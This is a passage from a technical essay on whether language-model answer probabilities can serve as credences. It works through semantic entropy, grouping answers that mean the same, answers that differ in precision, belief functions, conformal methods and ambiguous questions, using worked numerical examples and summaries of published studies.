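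A preference for the letter A is harder to excuse this way. The letter doesn't help the model recall evidence about the capital of Australia, and the preference appears across subjects, so it is better to treat it as a measurement error and correct for it. The same applies to a letter probability that describes only the rare answers that do not begin with "Sure". Both problems make letter probabilities a poor measure of a model's credences, but neither shows that the model lacks them.

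The effects of splitting an option are a more serious difficulty because they may be part of the judgment itself. If Tversky and Koehler are right that people attach probabilities to descriptions, a person may have no single degree of belief in the proposition that Anna lives in Paris, only one for each way of dividing up the alternatives. The same could be true of a model. The comparison with people removes an objection to credences in models, but it does not show whether the credence would be the 0.80 or the 0.73 in Anna's table.

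## Adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same

Without a list of options in the prompt, an answer's probability is again split among its different wordings. The direct remedy is to group those wordings into a meaning class, a set of strings that express the same answer to the question, and add up their probabilities to get the class probability. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) turned this idea into an algorithm that most later work builds on. The algorithm computes semantic entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability spreads over different meanings.

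### The algorithm

Besides the model that answers the question, the program needs an entailment model, a smaller language model that classifies pairs of texts by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

1. The program asks the same question several times, usually ten, and records each answer and its probability.
2. The first answer starts the first class. The program compares every further answer with the first member of each existing class, putting the question in front of both. If each answer entails the other, the new one joins the class. An answer that matches no class starts its own.
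3. The program adds up the probabilities of the strings in each class.
4. It computes the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ P(c) × ln P(c), summed over all classes c.

The question has to be included because a short answer such as "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to that question.

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and two equally likely classes have an entropy of 0.69 nats. The table shows made-up probabilities for answers to a question about the capital of Australia.

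| Answer | Probability of the string | Class probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 | |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 | |
| "Sydney" | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| "It's Sydney" | 0.05 | |

The entropy of the five strings is 1.42 nats, but the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. The difference of about 0.8 nats is the average uncertainty about the wording once the meaning is known.

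Semantic entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it cannot be a credence in any one of them. If one answer had a class probability of 0.86 and four others had 0.035 each, the entropy would be 0.60, almost the same as in the Canberra and Sydney example, where the leading answer has a class probability of 0.70. Only the class probability could be a degree of belief in the leading answer.

### Weighting strings or counting samples

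A program can only estimate the class probabilities from the strings it has sampled. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of doing this. The weighted version adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each class and divides by the total for all sampled strings. The discrete version ignores the probabilities and uses each class's share of the samples, so it also works with models whose developers do not reveal token probabilities.

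Suppose ten samples contain "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" three times. Counting the samples gives Canberra 0.70. Weighting the distinct strings by their probabilities gives it 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, because "It's Sydney" was not sampled, so its probability is missing from the total. Each distinct string should enter the weighted sum only once. If a program added a string's probability each time the string appeared, Canberra's share would approach 0.76 as the number of samples grew.

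The weighted version works well for short answers, where a few strings cover most of the probability. For long answers, almost every sample is a new string with a tiny probability. Incidental words can make one sample a thousand times as probable as another with the same meaning, so a single string may dominate the estimate, a problem that counting avoids.

The entropy formula also changed between the two papers. The 2023 formula averages −ln P(c) over the classes found, giving rare and common classes equal weight, and yields 0.78 for the example. The 2024 formula weights each class by its probability and yields 0.61.

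### Why length-normalized probabilities do not add up

Farquhar and colleagues replaced each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, a method called length normalization, so that long answers do not dominate the entropy. They acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. It is a serious problem for a class probability, because a geometric mean is not the probability of any event, and neither is a sum of them.

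Suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" are one token each, the two answers with "It's" are three tokens, and "The capital is Canberra" is four. The normalized values for the Canberra class are then 0.40, 0.58 and 0.56, which add up to 1.55, and those for the Sydney class are 0.25 and 0.37, which add up to 0.62. Since these sums can exceed 1, Farquhar and colleagues divide each class's sum by the total for all classes, which gives a plausible 0.71 for Canberra.

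Now suppose the model stops using the two longer wordings and says just "Canberra" with a probability of 0.70. The class probability has not changed, but Canberra's normalized share drops to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.62), or 0.53. The result again depends on how the model words its answer, which the grouping was meant to prevent.

*CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still defines the probability of a class as a sum of length-normalized probabilities. Anyone who wants to read a class's probability as a credence needs to know whether the summed probabilities were length-normalized.

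### The original experiments

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models from Meta, with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets: TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia from memory, and CoQA, where it answers questions about a passage. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough of its wording with a reference answer.

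The measure of success was the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Entropy of strings, length-normalized | 0.80 | 0.75 |
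| Number of meaning classes | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, the ten samples fell into 3.9 classes on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Grouping by meaning improved on the best entropy of strings by only two or three hundredths.

The gap was larger in the 2024 study, which covered six post-trained models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, including biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems. Answers were about a sentence long. GPT-3.5 judged entailment and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for the entropy of strings. The discrete version did about as well as the weighted one. Grouping may have mattered more because full sentences can be reworded in more ways than trivia answers.

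Neither study sampled from the model's unmodified distribution throughout. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, detected errors best. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but restricted the model to its 50 most likely tokens, and within those to the most likely ones that together had 90% of the probability. Both choices are reasonable for catching errors, but they tend to inflate the share of the most common answer, so the sample shares don't estimate the class probabilities under the unmodified distribution at a temperature of 1.

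### Classes that never turn up

Ten samples miss a class with a probability of 0.05 about 60% of the time. Suppose one class has a probability of 0.70 and six others have 0.05 each, so that the true semantic entropy is 1.15. A typical set of ten samples might contain seven answers from the first class and one from each of three others. The discrete version then gives 0.94, because three of the seven classes are missing.

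McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, treat this as the ecologists' problem of estimating how many species a survey has missed. Many species seen only once are a sign that more remain unseen. If n samples fall into k classes, and f₁ of those classes appear exactly once, the estimated number of classes is

k × n / (n − f₁)

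In the example this gives 4 × 10/7 = 5.7, which is closer to the true seven than the observed four. The formula divides by zero when every sample is in a class of its own. In that case McCabe and colleagues use a different count, calculated from the entailment model's probabilities. Otherwise they use the larger of the two estimates.

They use the estimated number of classes to correct the entropy. The correction first scales down the observed shares to leave some probability for unseen classes. It then divides each class's contribution by the chance that ten samples would include a class of that size, which gives rare classes more weight. The correction can overshoot: an older version that uses only the formula above turns 0.94 into 1.43 in the example.

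McCabe and colleagues tested their estimator on real questions from four datasets, using five models. They compared estimates from ten samples with a reference based on 100 samples and the strings' probabilities. Their estimator had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. For Gemma 3 on HotpotQA, where the discrete version was already close to the reference, it fell only from 0.09 to 0.06.

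This bias affects the entropy but not the class probability. If the program samples from the unmodified distribution, a class's share of the samples is a noisy but unbiased estimate of its probability. For a class probability of 0.70, the standard error is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.05 with 100. Kuhn and colleagues considered the total probability of a meaning intractable because it includes every possible wording, but counting samples gives an estimate of that total without listing the wordings.

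The weighted version has a different problem. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the question of whose coronation William Walton's march "Crown Imperial" was written for. The paper compares two cases in which a model gives the same answers, but the total probability of the strings that were not sampled differs.

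| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| George VI (two spellings) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three other answers, each | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Strings not sampled | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| George VI after dividing by the sampled total | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Dividing by the sampled total removes the difference between the two cases. Without that step, the figures at least limit the class probability to between 0.50 and 0.70 in the first case and between 0.25 and 0.85 in the second. The lower limits assume that none of the unseen strings are further wordings of "George VI", and the upper limits assume that all of them are. These limits require the actual probabilities of complete strings, including the end-of-sequence marker, not length-normalized ones.

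Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues propose assigning the unseen probability to the whole set of possible answers and then dividing it equally among them. With five possibilities, George VI gets 0.50 + 0.20/5 = 0.54 in the first case and 0.25 + 0.60/5 = 0.37 in the second. The entropy is now higher in the second case, as it should be. But the figures depend on the number of possibilities, much as the probability of "Paris" depended on how a list divided up the alternatives.

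### Errors in the test for equivalence

If the entailment model wrongly separates "The capital is Canberra" from the other two wordings, the probability of the Canberra class falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and the semantic entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.90. If it wrongly merges the Canberra and Sydney answers, the entropy falls to 0. Drawing more samples does not correct either mistake.

Kuhn and colleagues checked by hand 300 of the entailment model's decisions on each dataset and found about 93% correct on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, only 61 of 100 decisions were correct.

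The test's decisions can also be inconsistent. Suppose it matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three end up in one class. If A comes first, B joins it, but the program compares C only with A and gives C its own class. If the three answers are equally probable, the entropy is 0 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter but found most of their cases clear-cut.

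Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this test, rather than the formula that follows it, is what limits the method. They put together sets of 1,000 pairs of answers that they expected to be difficult:

- Entailment models gave pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence, a mean similarity of only 0.29.
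- Sentence encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Answers that name Paris and Madrid share nearly all their other words.
- The answering model's own internal representations gave 0.87 to contradictory pairs with the same ending.

Hoche and colleagues chose pairs of answers that differed in length, so their low figure for entailment models does not contradict the 93% that Kuhn and colleagues reported. Together, the two figures suggest that the entailment test works when answers have a similar format and fails when a model mixes single words with whole sentences.

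Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to recognize factual equivalence. Its input is the question and one answer at a time. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, had another language model mark them as right or wrong, and formed triplets of two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question. Training moved the embeddings of the two right answers closer together and pushed the wrong answer's embedding away. Because all three answers concern the same topic, the encoder had to separate them by the fact in dispute. When the wrong answers came from other questions instead, one method's average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.705.

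They then put the new encoder into seven existing uncertainty scores and evaluated these on 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images. Performance improved in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and the best score of any method rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Since the formulas were unchanged, this is good evidence that the earlier test for sameness of meaning had limited their performance. The starting value of 0.610 is far below the 0.790 from 2024, but the models, questions and entailment judge were all different.

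The training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same, but answers that differ in precision do not. It also never includes pairs of wrong answers that mean the same, so Hoche and colleagues checked whether the encoder still groups such answers. The encoder gave two ways of saying that the capital of France is Madrid a similarity of 0.98. This is only one example, but it is the right result, because a test of meaning should not depend on whether an answer is true.

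### Detecting errors and measuring credence

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore cannot show that a class's probability of 0.70 should count as a credence of 0.70. Showing that would require at least a calibration test.

The two goals can also conflict in a single case. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in every sample when asked for the capital of Australia. Its semantic entropy is 0, so an evaluator who wants to catch errors will count this as a failure of the method. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to such methods, which they describe as clustering that measures a model's consistency and misses errors it makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues had aimed to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to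 the next. But if the model really believes that Sydney is the capital, a class probability near 1 accurately measures its credence, and a measure of credence should not flag the error.

However, a post-trained model may always give its best guess, so consistency does not prove belief. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty is the spread of the model's predictions, which has no correct value to check against. Confidence is the model's belief that its answer is right, which researchers can compare with whether the answer is right. They find that most studies evaluate uncertainty scores by how well the scores predict correctness, as if they measured confidence.

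If different methods measured the same degree of belief, they should at least agree on which questions a model is least sure about. Chen and colleagues compared semantic entropy with the probability that Qwen2.5-32B gave to "True" when judging its own answers to a set of science questions. They listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Only about 15% of the questions on one list were also on the other (a Jaccard index of 0.080), while two random lists would share 10%. For this model and dataset, at most one of the two scores can be a good guide to where the model's credence is lowest.

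### Who decides what counts as the same answer

The answering model produces the strings, and an entailment model, another language model, or a researcher's rule sorts them into classes. Dixon stresses that the answering model does not supply these classes and that evaluators should therefore define them in advance, with a separate category for answers that fit none of them.

In practice, researchers often adjust the grouping to improve the results. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) groups answers by the distance between their encodings, using the thresholds that give the highest AUROC for each combination of model and dataset. The selected limit on how loose a class may be was stricter for Falcon than for Llama 2 Chat, so the same two answers could share a class for one model but not the other. Tuning the thresholds this way is sensible for building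 an error detector, but whether two sentences mean the same should not depend on which model wrote them.

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if each entailed the other. To check claims in biographies, they used an entailment model that missed more matches, and they loosened the rule to require only that one answer entail the other and neither contradict the other. Only the looser rule treats a year and an exact date in that year as the same answer.

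Dixon treats the class totals as measurements that still need calibration. In the medical example, the phrases for an urgent case have a total probability of 0.60, but calibration on other cases might turn the totals into a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent. The 0.51 estimates how likely the condition is given the evidence, and Dixon explicitly does not present it as the model's true belief.

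When an outside judge groups the answers, the class probability of 0.70 is the probability that the model will give an answer the judge counts as "Canberra". This is what a reader of the answers wants to know, provided they would group them the same way. But a credence belongs to the model, so the classes should arguably follow the distinctions the model itself makes. An outside judge that groups two names for one drug will add their probabilities together, even if the answering model treats them as rival answers. Researchers could get closer to the model's own distinctions by using the answering model to judge which of its answers are equivalent.

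## Answers that differ in precision

Two answers can mean different things and both be right. Suppose a model is asked when a certain bridge opened, and it answers "12 May 1932" with probability 0.30, "1932" with 0.40, "the 1930s" with 0.10 and "1941" with 0.20. The exact date entails the year, and the year entails the decade, but not the other way round. The clustering algorithm groups only answers that entail each other, so it puts each of these four in its own cluster.

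| Answer | Class probability | Sum over answers that entail it | Sum over answers compatible with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 May 1932" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| "1932" | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| "the 1930s" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "1941" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The class "1932" has a probability of only 0.40, but the answer "12 May 1932" also implies that the bridge opened in 1932. Counting both answers gives 0.70. Adding "the 1930s", which is compatible with 1932 but doesn't specify the year, gives 0.80. The class probabilities would also break a rule if treated as credences, because "1932" entails "the 1930s", and a proposition should have at least as much credence as any proposition that entails it, yet "the 1930s" has the lower probability.

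A looser test for sameness of meaning does not help much. If the program merges two answers whenever one entails the other, the first three form a class with a probability of 0.80, and the semantic entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.50. That probability is right for "the 1930s" but far too high for "12 May 1932". The looser test can also put contradictory answers in one class. "12 May 1932" and "3 June 1932" both entail "1932", so both would join a class that starts with "1932".

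Summing over entailing answers avoids this because one answer can count towards several sums. The sums always satisfy the rule, since any answer that entails "1932" also entails "the 1930s". They also give probabilities for propositions that never appear as answers. For example, "the 1940s" gets 0.20 from "1941".

### Belief and plausibility

The two sums have the same form as two quantities in Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalization of probability theory that separates randomness from ignorance. The theory distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities, so some mass can go to a whole decade without favouring any year in it. *Plausible reasoning from spatial observations* (2013), which credits the theory to Dempster (1967) and Shafer (1976), defines two functions of a set B, where m(A) is the mass of the set A:

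belief(B) = Σ m(A), summed over all A contained in B

plausibility(B) = Σ m(A), summed over all A that overlap with B

If A is the set of possibilities in which an answer is true, A is contained in B when the answer entails B, and overlaps B when the answer is compatible with B. The proposition that the bridge opened in 1932 has belief 0.70 and plausibility 0.80. Its negation has belief 0.20, so the two beliefs add up to only 0.90. The remaining 0.10 is assigned to the answer "the 1930s", which entails neither.

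A belief function is compatible with many probability distributions, and *Local Differential Privacy for Belief Functions* (2022) treats these distributions as a set to choose from when more information arrives. In the example, any credence in 1932 from 0.70 to 0.80 would fit. Spreading the 0.10 evenly over the decade's ten years would give 0.71.

The arithmetic works for any collection of answers, whatever the reasons for giving them. The analogy is more than formal only if the masses also measure the right kind of belief. *Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) describes m(A) as "a measure of belief committed exactly to A", so the 0.40 for "1932" would have to be belief that supports the year but no particular day. This would require the model always to give the most precise answer that its information supports, and the frequencies of its answers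 to match its degrees of belief.

Speakers often break the first condition. Someone who knows the exact date may say "1932" because it is shorter, or because nobody needs the day. The sum for "12 May 1932" is then too low as a measure of belief, though the sum for "1932" is unaffected. If the speaker says "the 1930s" for either reason, the sum for "1932" is too low as well.

Models also give answers that are more precise than their knowledge supports. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". The year is right, but the days look like guesses to fill a familiar date format. Each date's class probability overstates what the model knows about the day, but the sum for 1958 is still a sensible measure of its confidence in the year. Summing over entailing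 answers can therefore work despite invented detail, provided the detail is finer than the proposition, but it doesn't work when answers are vaguer than they need to be. Asking "In which year did the bridge open?" would reduce that problem, because "the 1930s" would no longer answer the question.

### Scoring and choosing the level of precision

Ordinary tests usually accept answers at only one level of precision, so "1958" counts as wrong if the reference answer is a full date. Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA QA, a test of 12,452 questions, each with a list of correct answers from the finest to the coarsest. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex", and "England". A language model wrote the coarser answers from descriptions in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A response is accurate if it matches any answer on the list. It also gets an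 informativeness score of exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the position of the finest match and λ sets how quickly the score falls for coarser answers.

The same paper introduces Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which samples several responses and then has a language model state what they have in common, or answer "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. For example, the three dates for Bils become "1958".

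Yona and colleagues tested two versions of Google's PaLM 2. With ordinary decoding, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models nearly always gave specific answers, right or wrong. With response aggregation (DRAG), the gain was nearly 20 points. For the smaller version, DRAG reduced the share of wrong answers from 50% to 35–37% and raised the share of coarse but correct answers from about 5% to 20%. Telling the model to answer "I don't know" when unsure cut errors about as much, but it then gave that answer 20% of the time, compared with 7% for DRAG.

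For little-known people and places, accuracy fell steeply when only the most precise answer counted as correct, but changed little when a correct answer at any level of precision counted. Some of the less precise correct answers may reflect guesswork rather than knowledge. Yona and colleagues point out that anyone can guess "Russia" as the birthplace of a person with a Russian-sounding name.

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) use a rule that is almost exactly a threshold on the sum over entailing answers. They sample 20 responses about a person's date or place of birth or death and pick the finest value that at least 16 of them support. If the bridge answers appeared in proportion to their probabilities, 14 of 20 would support 1932 and 16 would support the 1930s, so the rule would select the decade. They then train the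 model to give the selected answer directly or, if the samples share no value, to say that it does not know.

Their evaluation gives a wrong answer −1, no answer 0, and a correct answer a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how much it narrows down the possibilities. For dates, the score is

ln(1000 / w) / ln(1000 / (1/365)),

where w is the length of the stated period in years. An exact day scores 1, a year 0.54 and a decade 0.36. This makes the difference between the two sums matter for the bridge. If 1932 has a 0.70 chance of being right, answering "1932" has an expected score of 0.70 × 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.08, slightly below the 0.09 for "the 1930s". If the chance is 0.80, "1932" is clearly better, at 0.23.

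The table shows average scores on dates for four open models. In the column "Shortened", the researchers cut every date to the same level, whichever gave the best score on the test questions. This was the century for LFM and the year for the other three.

| Model | Original answers | DRAG | Shortened | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
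| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, which means many of its wrong dates had the right year. DRAG helped three of the four models but hurt Ministral, and with LFM the aggregation step sometimes repeated parts of the prompt. Training clearly beat a uniform cut for two models, but not for Gemma. Results for places were also mixed.

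In all four models, training was more likely to make an answer coarser when the model's original confidence had been low. The effect also appeared on three sets of questions outside the training topics. This kind of training could bring a model closer to what the Dempster–Shafer reading requires, because its vague answers would come from disagreement among its samples rather than from a tendency to be brief. But the 80% threshold discards smaller differences in confidence.

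A simple program can work out which of two dates is more precise, but on other topics even people often disagree about which answer is more precise. Two annotators who compared 200 pairs of answers agreed on 68% of them. Ellinger and Groh also tried *Granuscore* (2026), an automatic measure of precision that needs no reference answers, but it matched the final human labels less well than a word count did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

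### Entailment sets

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) define the entailment set of an answer y as the set of all statements that entail it:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}

An answer's entailment set contains every answer that entails it, and the answer is correct exactly when the full truth is in that set. "Kentucky" is a correct answer to where Abraham Lincoln was born because "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails it. A vaguer answer has a larger entailment set, which is more likely to contain the truth. The belief sum for the bridge also uses an entailment set, but it measures how often the model's own answers fall in the set, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto control how often the truth does.

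Their method removes doubtful claims from long answers:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. The program scores each claim, for example by how many of five further answers contain it.
3. For each of n calibration questions with human labels, the program finds the lowest cut-off that is safe, meaning that this cut-off and every higher one leave only true claims.
4. It sorts these n cut-offs and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the user accepts.

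With 25 calibration questions and α = 0.2, the program uses the 21st lowest cut-off. If a new question comes from the same source as the others, its lowest safe cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 26 possible ranks among them, so the probability that it is no higher than the chosen cut-off is at least 21/26, or about 0.81.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. On biographies, the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80% while keeping roughly half the claims. On questions typed into Google, it raised the share from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points.

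The guarantee holds on average over questions. An 80% target could mean 99% for famous people and 50% for obscure ones, so the target is not a credence in any particular answer. The implementation also deletes claims instead of making them vaguer. For example, it can drop "12 May 1932" but not replace it with "1932".

Later methods do make claims vaguer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims to be less specific, and reports a clear trade-off between accuracy and precision on two sets of factual questions. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applies the idea to each claim in long texts. Across five models and two benchmarks, it improved a measure of the trade-off between errors and retained information by up to 35.61% over other methods. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the definition of entailment to cases where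 several true claims together imply another, as the steps of a proof do.

### Graded similarity

Another approach measures how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into classes. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers and run an entailment model on every pair in both directions. Each direction adds 1 to the pair's score for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral relation and 0 for a contradiction. "12 May 1932" and "1932" therefore score 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, two wordings of the same date score 2, and "1932" and "1941" score 0.

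The program treats the answers as points in a network whose links have these weights. It forms the matrix L, which has each point's total weight on the diagonal and the negative link weights elsewhere, and then calculates

K = e^(−tL),

where t controls how far similarity spreads through the network. After rescaling K so that its diagonal entries are equal and sum to 1, the program calculates −Σ λ ln λ over the eigenvalues λ of the result. This quantity is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for quantum systems.

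For two answers and t = 1, the entropy is 0.69 if they contradict each other, 0.19 if one entails the other, and 0.09 if they are equivalent. Semantic entropy with equally weighted answers is 0.69 in the first two cases and 0 in the third. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure, obtained by a suitable choice of K.

They compared methods on 60 combinations of model and dataset, and the version described here outperformed each earlier method in most comparisons. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions and from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. But for Falcon 40B Instruct on one set of Google questions, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

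The method reduces the penalty for differences in precision, but because it adds the two directions of entailment together, its result does not show which answer is more specific. It also does not produce a probability for any answer. It can show that the answers about the bridge mostly agree, but not that the probability should be 0.70 for 1932 and 0.80 for the decade.

A correct but imprecise answer can also score low on similarity. Yona and colleagues scored PaLM 2 responses with BLEURT, a program that rates how close two texts are in meaning. Responses that matched the most precise reference answer averaged 0.83. Correct but less precise responses averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.26 for wrong ones.

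Two later methods keep the von Neumann entropy but change its inputs. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) splits it into parts for different sources of uncertainty. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) links possible tokens when they do not contradict each other. Plausibility is based on the same relation, which would also link the first three answers about the bridge but leave "1941" unlinked.

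### Whether less specific answers get more confidence

Researchers have tested models against the entailment rule in three ways, and the results mean different things.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, compared single words that could complete the same sentence, such as "dog" and "mammal" after "A Golden Retriever is a". In Google's Gemma 3 family, the broader word was more probable in 64.7% of cases for the model with 270 million parameters, 49.5% for 1 billion, 34.7% for 4 billion and 30.1% for 12 billion. The researchers rescaled the probabilities first, but this cannot change which of two words after the same text is more probable.

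The larger models are not necessarily less coherent. The two words are alternatives for the same place in the sentence, and people usually call a Golden Retriever a dog, so a model that predicts text better should often give the narrower word the higher probability. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, explicitly assumed that the frequencies of sampled answers equal credences. They used questions that take two steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They compared the share of the most common answer in 16 samples with its share when the prompt supplied the correct answer to the first step, such as the director's name. This information makes the question easier, so they expected at least as much confidence. For a Qwen model with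 30 billion parameters, the share was lower in 31% of cases when the prompt included this information.

Some of these cases may be coherent. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Smith directed the film and has learned Smith's birthplace but not Jones's. If the prompt says that Jones was the director, the model's confidence in its answer about the director's birthplace should fall. Chance differences between two sets of 16 samples also count as violations, although Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops were substantial. When they asked the model to state its confidence instead, the violation rate was only 4.9%, mainly because its stated confidence was nearly always close to certainty. A more direct test of precision would be to ask for the year and the decade in separate prompts and compare how often the model answers "1932" and "the 1930s".

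*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* tests the probabilities that models state for uncertain claims and for a more specific and a more general version of each. Averaged over seven models, the more specific version got a lower probability than the original claim in 58% of pairs, and the more general version got a higher one in 72%. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference.

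This test counted equal ratings as failures, and models often output round numbers, so the true rate of violations is lower than these figures suggest. For GPT-4o, the researchers also averaged the possible numerical answers, weighted by their token probabilities, to get more precise ratings. With this method, its success rate on 100 claims rose from 66% to 76% for specific versions and from 74% to 83% for general ones. Even if some of the remaining failures are ties, stated probabilities, unlike sums over entailing answers, do not automatically respect entailment.

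## Ambiguous questions and answers whose meaning depends on context

Adding up the probabilities of different wordings assumes that each wording expresses one proposition, but many strings can express several. Depending on the question, "Paris" can mean that Anna lives in Paris or that Paris is the capital of France. Sometimes the question doesn't settle which proposition the answer expresses.

### What a sentence says in a context

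The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished a sentence's character from its content. The character is the fixed meaning that every competent speaker knows, a rule that determines the sentence's content in each context. The content is what the sentence expresses in one context. "The shop is closed today" has the same character every day, but its content depends on the day it is said. Said on Monday, it has roughly the same content as "The shop was closed yesterday" said on Tuesday, although the two sentences differ in character. Credences belong to contents because contents are propositions.

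Words such as "today", "here" and "I", which philosophers call indexicals, each have one standing meaning but refer to different things in different contexts. "Bank" has two standing meanings, and context determines which one the speaker is using. Several people can also share a name. A question about how many sacks Clay Matthews made in his American football career has one answer for Clay Matthews Jr. and another for Clay Matthews III.

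Facts that change over time cause the same problem. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "Who is the president of this country?", which needs both a country and a date. The need for a date is less obvious when the question is whether the Packers or the Bears have won more games against each other, an example from *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A model that spreads its probability over three presidents because the prompt gives no year may still be certain who held office in each year.

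### Summing over the readings

If a question has several readings, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reading | question) × P(answer | question, reading), summed over all readings.

Cole and colleagues use this formula to separate doubt about what the question means from doubt about the answer. For example, "When was the first World Cup?" could refer, even within football, to the men's or the women's tournament. Suppose a model gives the men's tournament a weight of 0.6 and the women's 0.4, and is 95% sure of the right year for each.

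| Answer | On the men's reading | On the women's reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1930" | 0.95 | 0 | 0.57 |
| "1991" | 0 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model has little doubt about the date of either tournament, but someone who read 0.57 as a credence would conclude that it is quite unsure when the first World Cup took place. Grouping answers by meaning does not help, because the 0.57 already includes every wording of "1930". A model that considered only the men's tournament and could not decide between 1930 and 1991 might produce the same totals.

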